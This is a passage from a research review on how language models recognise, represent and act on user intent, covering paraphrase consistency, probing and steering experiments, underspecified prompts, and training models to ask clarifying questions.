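The method of Snell and colleagues already allows different templates for the teacher and student, so this would require little change to the method. But it would require reliable paraphrases, and the student would still learn any mistake the teacher makes on $x$ and extend it to $x'$.

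## Experiments on recognising the same intent in different words

Showing the teacher one wording and the student another would train a model to answer both alike, which only helps if the user wants the same thing in both cases. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, later retitled *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, therefore set two conditions for understanding a user's intent:

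- **Consistency:** if two prompts express the same intent, the model gives them the same distribution of responses, $\pi(\cdot \mid p_1) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_2)$.
- **Sensitivity:** if they express different intents, the two distributions differ.

Taken strictly, this would count "three" and "3" as different responses, so in practice they compare a value extracted from each response, such as a number.

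The second condition needs an unusual definition of intent. "How much is 1 + 2?" and "How many sides does a triangle have?" are different questions, but a good model answers 3 to both. To handle such cases, the 2025 version of the paper defines an intent by the responses the user expects. A question about a coin toss and one about the sign of a random number then share an intent if both call for 1 or 0 with equal probability. This definition leaves out why the user is asking, which people often include in intent.

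### Dividing variation among intent, phrasing and chance

Kunievsky and Evans used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, with 24 in each of five areas, including transport and personal finance. Each question has a slot, and changing the word or phrase in it changes the intent. For example, one question asks how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of some activity, and the slot can hold any of twelve activities, including walking, running and typing.

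GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. At least one had to be Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure and vocabulary. GPT-4.1 then rejected any result that changed the meaning or the speaker's perspective. From 500 paraphrases of each question, Kunievsky and Evans used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) to pick the ten that differed most. Five models answered each version 25 times at temperature 1, giving almost 1.8 million responses.

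Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases and judged that 95% and 91% kept the original intent. Between them they objected to 25 paraphrases, but they agreed on only three of those, so the doubtful cases are hard to identify. Keeping the ten most different versions may have made this worse, because paraphrases with distant embeddings are more likely to differ in meaning.

Brittlebench ran each prompt only once, so it couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. With repeated responses, the variance of the answers $v$ splits into three parts:

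$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{randomness}}$$

Here $I$ is the intent and $p$ is a prompt that expresses it. Suppose a model answers the question about kilocalories twice for each combination of two activities and two wordings:

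| Activity | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 200, 300 | 300, 400 | 300 |
| Running | 400, 500 | 500, 600 | 500 |

- The average for each activity is 100 away from the overall average of 400, so intent contributes 100² = 10,000.
- The average for each wording is 50 away from its activity's average, so phrasing contributes 50² = 2,500.
- Each answer is 50 away from the average for its prompt, so randomness also contributes 2,500.

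The total is 15,000, of which intent accounts for 67% and phrasing and randomness for 17% each. Kunievsky and Evans summarise the result with an index that combines the intent share $S$ with $M = S/(S + A)$, where $A$ is the phrasing share. $M$ is the fraction of the variation caused by the prompt that comes from its intent. The index is the harmonic mean of $M$ and $S$, $2MS/(M+S)$, which is high only if both are high. In the example, $M$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.73.

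Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and randomness for most of the rest. In Llama 3.3 70B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, intent accounted for about 50%. The smaller Gemma did about as well as the much larger Llama, so training probably matters as well as size. The averages hide large differences between questions:

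| Question | Model | Intent | Phrasing | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Average waiting time, for various services | Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Monthly hours a city's social planning department spends on tasks such as event coordination | Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 69% | 14% |

For event coordination, some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others often more than 100.

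The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, and this increase was proportionally greater than the increase in their sensitivity to intent. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that this reflects overfitting to surface features of the text. It could also be that larger models detect small differences in meaning that the filters missed. They argue that such differences are unlikely to explain the gap between models, because every model received the same prompts, but a model that detects finer differences in meaning would react to them more. The size of the phrasing effect is also uncertain, since its average share was 16% in one of their robustness checks and 27% in another.

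A high index doesn't show that the model inferred the right intent. If the model in the example swapped its answers for walking and running, all three shares and the index would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans similarly note that a model trained only on economic data from 2020 might answer questions about 2023 consistently but wrongly. Where correct answers exist, they suggest applying the same division to whether each response is right.

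### Recognition or evaluation

In those questions, a change of intent is visible in the text, as when "running" replaces "walking". Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied intent more broadly, as what a person hopes to get by sending a message. Someone who shares a finished project may want recognition or a critical evaluation, and the same message can serve either purpose.

Each of Kwon's messages ended with a text such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The two versions of a message differed only in the sentence before this text, where the sender either said they rarely shared such things but were proud of this one, or asked for blunt criticism before publishing. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight phrasings of each intent to make 120 messages.

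Kwon then trained a probe, a small classifier like those that Haller and colleagues used, to identify the intent from the model's hidden state just before its reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. As a control, a second classifier received only each message's word counts. If that classifier also succeeded on unseen phrasings, the probe might be detecting only a difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of message.

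Kwon repeated the test with three variations. The table gives accuracy, where 0.50 is guessing.

| Intents compared | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, stated | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| The same, with an explicit instruction in both versions | 0.69 | 0.96–1.00 |
| The same, implied by context | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Support or help, implied by context | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

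The experiment in the second row addresses the objection that only the evaluation messages had contained an instruction. In the third row, the sender gave a clue, such as that the object was a birthday present or part of a portfolio, instead of stating a wish. In the fourth row, the sender described a difficulty and wanted either a sympathetic listener or a solution. The second row covers four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the other rows cover six with 3 to 14 billion.

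In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy on the main contrast rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24, which suggests that the network computes the distinction gradually. The probe also scored 0.99 on two base models, so the representation seems to come from pretraining.

Word counts are a weak control, though, because they treat "blunt" and "harsh" as unrelated. A general-purpose sentence embedding might also recognise unseen requests for criticism, and comparing it with the probe would show how much the probe detects beyond ordinary similarity of meaning. The implied intents are a more informative test, but mentioning a birthday present also makes a message warmer, so the probe may be detecting warmth instead of intent. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy was 0.83 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. Warmth therefore can't explain all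 of the probe's accuracy, but the representation of implied intent carries over imperfectly between contexts.

### Acting on the represented intent

Kwon next examined the models' replies to 60 people who wanted recognition. A reply met this intent if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback or help. Software identified such offers from a list of phrases, and its results matched the majority judgement of three human raters on 88% of a sample of replies.

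The table gives the share of replies that matched the intent, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the effect of steering, which changes the model's hidden state while it generates a reply.

| Model | By default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% (53–77) | 98% (95–100) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% (47–72) | 95% (88–100) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% (45–68) | 85% (75–93) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% (72–92) | 90% (81–97) |
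| Mistral 7B | 88% (80–95) | 92% (83–98) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% (87–98) | 96% (91–100) |

The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models. By default, three of the models acted on the intent in most replies, but the other three often failed to. Those three have at most 8 billion parameters, but Mistral 7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini acted on the intent in most replies, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

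Even the first three models made some use of the intent, so "represented but not used" is an overstatement. They offered feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted recognition, compared with 68–80% of those who asked for criticism.

To steer a model, Kwon took the probe's weights $w$ at one layer, which point in the direction that best separates the two intents, and added that direction to the hidden state:

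$$h' = h + c\,\bar n\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer and $c$ sets the steering strength. In Qwen2.5 3B, the share of replies that followed the intent rose from 65% without steering to 82% at $c = 0.5$ and 98% at $c = 1$. At $c = 1.5$ the replies became incoherent.

Steering had almost no effect at layer 24 (67%), where the probe was already perfect, but at layer 28 it raised the share to 100%. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the intent several layers before using it. The same delay might occur for information that a model does act on, and Kwon acknowledges that the experiment did not include this comparison.

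The controls for steering are less convincing than those for the probe. Kwon steered 24 messages towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies contained feedback when steered towards evaluation. The difference was 14 in Qwen2.5 3B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. None of 48 random directions matched these differences, but the best random ones reached 13 and 15. In the test of support and help, random directions changed behaviour at least as much as the learned one, so Kwon reports that result as a failure.

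Steering also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. Among senders who wanted blunt criticism, the share who got any feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. A direction that suppressed feedback regardless of what the sender wanted would have the same effect. Kwon counters that the steering direction was almost at right angles to one fitted to the feedback in the replies (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13), but directions at nearly right angles can still have similar effects on later layers. The experiment shows that steering changed the models' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the models were then acting on the sender's intent.

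An ordinary prompt that stated the intent explicitly worked nearly as well, raising Qwen2.5 3B's score to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%, apparently because the model interpreted this as a cue to help.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover some information from the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the classifier may have learned something only correlated with the property being probed, and that later layers may never use that property.

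Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much a probe and a model rely on the same information. They used software to break the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of separate features, then ranked the features twice, by their weight in a probe for truth and by their influence on the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed 13% of the model's answers, removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. So some of the information a probe uses does affect the answer, but the probe's weights alone don't identify which.

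A correct probe paired with a wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which a model chooses between labels 0 and 1. Label 0 always scores 0, while label 1 scores −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model therefore always chooses 0 and is wrong whenever the answer is 1, even though the score for label 1 shows which answer is right. Adding 1.5 to that score would correct every error. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-3, where moving the cut-off between labels recovered much of the lost accuracy.

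Finding information inside a model doesn't guarantee a way to make the model use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A probe ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards, and intervening on the model's internal workings did not correct the errors. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first measures ranking and the second depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous. Still, Kwon's success with steering may not extend to other tasks.

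### What this could mean for fine-tuning

If a model already represents an intent, fine-tuning may only need to teach it to use that representation, which should take fewer examples than teaching it to recognise the intent from scratch. This is an inference from Kwon's results, since Kwon steered models but did not fine-tune them.

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models two replies to the same remark and asked what each speaker intended. For example, a colleague asked about going to the gym might say yes and explain why, or joke about never doing anything else on a Friday. An LLM judge scored base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at about 6 out of 10, which suggests they already had a good part of the ability. After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, models generally scored 8 or more. The scores don't show whether this improvement came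 from better inference or from better-written explanations.

The closest test of the inference concerns other judgements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning and usually further stages. For statements containing a negation, probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected those answers, as expected if the inference is correct.

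When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training instead made their answers less accurate on average, though probes again did well. Laubrock measured this with $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative when it tends to get them the wrong way round. On summaries of textbook chapters, the $d'$ of Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning.

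To find out what had changed, Laubrock copied hidden states from the base model into the fine-tuned one at a middle layer. Copying the states for the summary left $d'$ near zero, at −0.11, while copying the states for the question after the summary restored it to 0.41. At that layer, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states for the summary also accounted for part of the change, so fine-tuning had partly changed how the model represented the summary too.

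Laubrock also tested the effect of adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data while leaving the rest unchanged. The model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but what probes could detect in the texts changed little. A fairly small number of examples can therefore change how a model uses information it already represents.

But the same training made the model mislabel chat messages, taking human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Features that indicate AI writing in news articles can indicate human writing in a chat, and the model had apparently learned to rely on the news cues. Training on user intent could fail in a similar way. A model trained to praise people who share hobby projects might learn to respond to the hobby rather than the wish for recognition, and then praise someone who wanted their birdhouse criticised.

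## Experiments with requests that leave information out

Every message in Kwon's experiments contained some clue to what the sender wanted, even if it was only that the birdhouse was a birthday present. Many real requests contain no such clue. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats omission as a common feature of human language. Someone who asks for a Portuguese translation of a letter may want the Brazilian or the European variety, and if neither the request nor the context shows which, the model can't infer it.

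### The limit set by missing information

Suppose 70% of the people who send this request want Brazilian Portuguese and 30% want European. They all send the same words in the same context, so the model has the same probability $q$ of choosing Brazilian for each of them. Its chance of satisfying a randomly chosen user is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

When 70% of users want Brazilian Portuguese but their requests don't specify a variety, always choosing Brazilian satisfies the most users, 70%. A model that chose Brazilian 70% of the time, to match the users, would satisfy only 58%. Training can teach a model which variety is more common, but it can't raise the share of satisfied users above 70%, and a human translator with the same information would face the same limit.

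This limit is separate from prompt sensitivity. A model that chose Brazilian Portuguese for every wording of the request would be perfectly invariant and still wrong for 30% of users. It would be wrong for the same people every time, since someone in Lisbon who never mentions Portugal would always get the Brazilian version.

The model needs more information to do better. It may already have some, such as earlier letters from the same user to addresses in Lisbon. Otherwise it has to follow the common default or ask the user.

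### When a question is worth its cost

Let $g$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$c < (1-g)L$$

Suppose it takes the user 15 seconds to read and answer the question.

| Request | Chance that the guess is right | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
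|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long letter | 70% | 5 minutes | 90 seconds | Ask |
| One-line note | 70% | 30 seconds | 9 seconds | Guess |
| Long letter to an address in Lisbon | 98% | 5 minutes | 6 seconds | Guess |

The first two rows have the same uncertainty, but the better choice differs because a wrong translation of a one-line note is easy to replace. If the model were about to have 10,000 leaflets printed, asking would be worthwhile even if it had a 98% chance of being right.

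Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general version. The value of asking question $a$ after conversation $h$ is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the model's output and $U(y)$ is how much the user values that output. The first term is the highest expected value of the output when the model has the answer, and the second is the highest expected value without it. For the long letter, the difference is 90 seconds, before subtracting the time the question takes.

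When a request leaves many things open, the formula also indicates which question to ask first. In an example from the paper, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The model could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the wood is probably better if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

The calculation depends on the model assigning its guess the correct 70% probability of being right. If the model wrongly assigns 100%, it will never request the missing information.

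### How often a default is right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models do when a developer leaves requirements out of a prompt. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each, such as including a reminder about visas in travel advice. The requirements came from published prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and an analysis of errors by smaller models. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and software or an LLM judge checked the answers against all 20.

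The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, an early reasoning model. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its answers. This happened in 70.7% of cases for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and in 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a weather warning. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points.

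Much of what Yang and colleagues call guessing probably involves no inference about the developer. For example, a model that opens every answer with a summary will meet a requirement for one out of habit. The 41.1% therefore mainly measures how often the models' habits happened to match the list of requirements, which GPT-4o had helped to write.

A model update can change such habits. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points after an update, almost twice the figure for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. An application developer who had never asked for skimmable text, because the May version already produced it, would have had no warning of the change.

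### Whether fuller prompts reduce sensitivity

If a prompt leaves a requirement out, small changes elsewhere in the prompt might determine whether the model meets it. Yang and colleagues compared how often models met each requirement under different prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice that for stated ones. After they controlled for conflicts between requirements, the difference was much larger, with standard deviations of 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

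This is close to a direct test, but the prompts differed in which other requirements they contained, so they weren't rewordings of one request. Some of the difference also arises because models met 98.7% of requirements when these were stated one at a time, and a rate that close to 100% has little room to vary.

The most direct tests are still those by Pecher and colleagues and by Errica and colleagues, which found that clearer instructions made results much steadier across rewordings. But both studied classification, where a sentence or two can state everything the model needs. For open-ended work, the best evidence comes from the automatic rewriter in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*.

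But when a prompt states every requirement, models fail to meet some of them. When Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements into one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. The models met some requirements much less often even without any obvious conflict. For example, Llama's rate for mentioning transport options fell by 63.9 points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well handle longer lists.

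Searching for the best subset of requirements to state raised Llama's average compliance with all requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It worked mostly by dropping requirements that the model would have met anyway. This leaves the developer relying on default behavior that may change in the next version.

### Questions that depend on a picture

Sometimes the request leaves information out but the context supplies it. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had posted with images on nine Korean websites, including forums for gaming, science and programming. In a typical post, someone shows a metal fitting on a ceiling and asks, "How do I remove this?" They started with 86,052 posts and kept 653. The posts they discarded included questions that older models answered well and questions that didn't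 need the image.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote each question to include the details that the original relied on the image to show, and three people checked the rewrites. The rewritten version of the ceiling question describes a white hook-shaped hanger and the metal part left behind after it was removed. An LLM judge scored the answers against a checklist of one to five points per question and gave half marks for points partly met.

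Rewriting the requests raised the scores of all six models tested, by 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5-Nano, rose from 21.2% to 43.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. Choi and colleagues also gave two models access to web search.

| Model | Original question | Original, with search | Rewritten | Rewritten, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
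| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |

They conclude that search can't compensate for what users leave out, since the original questions with search still scored below the rewritten ones without it. A question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for. But search alone gave GPT-5 about 79% of the improvement that rewriting did, and GPT-5-Mini 75%, so it compensated for much of what was missing. Using both raised GPT-5's score by 11.7 points, well below the 17.1-point sum of the separate gains, which suggests that search and rewriting partly supply the same information.

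Rewriting also gave the models some information they would otherwise have had to work out. One user had posted a screenshot and asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three shown. The rewritten question named the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who gives the player the task. GPT-5.1 could use web search to confirm such names. A model that does better on the rewritten question may already have understood what the user wanted to know and failed only to recognise the game.

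The way Choi and colleagues selected the questions may also have inflated the gains. If they kept a question because its original wording happened to make the older models fail, almost any new wording might do better. A paraphrase that added no information would have measured this effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

In a smaller English test, rewriting 100 Stack Exchange questions raised scores by 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5-Nano gained the least, so the finding that small models benefit most doesn't hold in general. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger gains in Korean partly to cultural knowledge. When asked about orange bags beside a rural road, models suggested safety markers or wasp traps, but a Korean driver would recognise them as sandbags for winter snow. Stating the question more clearly doesn't supply that knowledge, and even the best score on rewritten questions without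 search was below 60%.

### Training a model to ask

When the context doesn't supply the missing information, the model has to ask for it, and it can learn to do this better. Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. To know exactly what was missing from each request, they started with the complete answer:

1. Take a detailed description of a photograph and have a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, split it into at least 20 separate details.
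2. Remove between 1 and 15 of them, with important details more likely to go, and have Gemini write a natural request from the rest.
3. Let Qwen question a simulated user. This is Gemini again, with access to the full description and instructions to answer only what the question asks.
4. Have Qwen write its final description, and have a judge check which of the removed details it contains.

One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole. The removed details included the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

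The reward is the share of removed details that the final description recovers:

$$r = \frac{\text{removed details recovered}}{\text{details removed}}$$

If the request lacks eight details and the description contains six of them, the reward is 0.75. Qwen made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. If Qwen guesses in every attempt that the sky is blue, that detail raises all 32 rewards equally and doesn't change which attempts are favoured. The training therefore mostly rewards good questions rather than easy guesses.

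Some of the simulated users could lose patience. If Qwen may ask at most $B$ questions, the chance that such a user answers no more than $b$ of them is

$$P(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of eight questions, the user stops after four or fewer about 35% of the time.

The table shows the share of missing details recovered on 78 new requests. When the model asked questions, it could ask one for each missing detail.

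| Model | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Before training, Qwen recovered 14.8% without asking questions and 27.7% with a patient user. The first figure shows how little a model could guess from these requests. Training barely changed that figure, so nearly all of the improvement came from better questions. Practice with impatient users gave no advantage, even when the test users were impatient too.

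The trained models had more trouble deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. This is unsurprising, because during training they always had a fixed number of questions and the reward included no penalty for asking. They learned what to ask but got no practice weighing a question against the user's time, which the guess-or-ask calculation requires.

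### The same model with real users

Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people test the original model and the one trained with patient users, over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The model asked up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop at any point. The software generated an image only after the questions ended.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
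|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first prompt, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The trained model gained almost twice as much, and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions. The difference was not significant in rounds with no answers or only one, as expected if the questions caused it.

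The study did not measure how satisfied participants were with the images, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice a gain of 0.016. The burden on users is also uncertain. They answered fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and their answers were about 17 words longer. They may have stopped sooner because they had said what mattered, or because they found the long questions tiresome. Some of the time saved may have come from less waiting, since the trained model generated about half as many tokens.

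### What simulated users can miss

The simulated user's impatience depended only on how many questions it had received, not on their quality or length. This model of impatience could not have produced the drop from 4.90 answers to 2.81. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulated users should do the same.

A simulated user also has a full description of the desired result from the start, whereas real users may not know what they want until they see a first attempt. They may also change their minds when a question raises an option they hadn't considered, or prefer to leave some choices to the model. The study with real people didn't test these situations either, because each participant had a fixed photograph to copy.

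Simulated answers can also be unrealistically helpful. An audit found that 31% of the answers to the model trained with patient users revealed at least two missing details, although the simulator was instructed to give one at a time. The model had nearly always asked about the right topic, so it wasn't simply getting the simulator to recite the description. But it would need to ask more questions if a person answered more narrowly. Finally, Gemini wrote the requests, answered the questions and judged the results, so any tendency in how it describes pictures could affect all three.

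### OpenAI's guidance on intent

Developers also have to decide how much a model should infer. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address, but should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

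In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

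A new part of the Spec covers earlier conversations and stored memories, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as evidence of people's intentions and preferences. Such evidence can raise the 70% in the translation example to 98%. But Mowshowitz reports that the model should not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. For instance, the model should not take a political side unless the user asks it to, even if it thinks the user would like that.

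These rules describe an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

### Inferring more or asking more

The best argument for inferring more is that users can't state everything. Participants in the image study could see the photograph and still left out details that good questions revealed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, long lists of requirements lowered compliance, and asking about every gap would take more time than most mistakes would. Taking a request literally is often impossible anyway. To answer "How do I remove this?", for example, the model has to work out from the picture what "this" is.

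A model has reason to ask because users may not notice a wrong guess. A user who receives a fluent translation in the wrong variety of Portuguese may send it without knowing that the model made a choice. Guesses also draw on assumptions the model has learned. Pranav M R and colleagues cite research in which these included negative stereotypes, and an experiment on shopping decisions in which nudges easily changed many models' choices until the models received an explicit profile of the user. When an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting files or paying an invoice, a wrong guess usually does enough harm to justify a question even if the model is fairly confident.

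Asking a clarifying question helps only if the model detects that something is missing, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity. If the model doesn't ask, interpreting the instruction literally at least makes its behaviour easier to predict, and the user can correct the instruction.

Inferring more could also increase prompt sensitivity, because the model has to treat wording as evidence of unstated wishes, as in the Bayesian account. It might answer "Can you look at my essay?" with general encouragement and "Could you check my essay?" with a list of corrections. Some users would mean different things by these requests, but others would mean the same thing and still get different answers.
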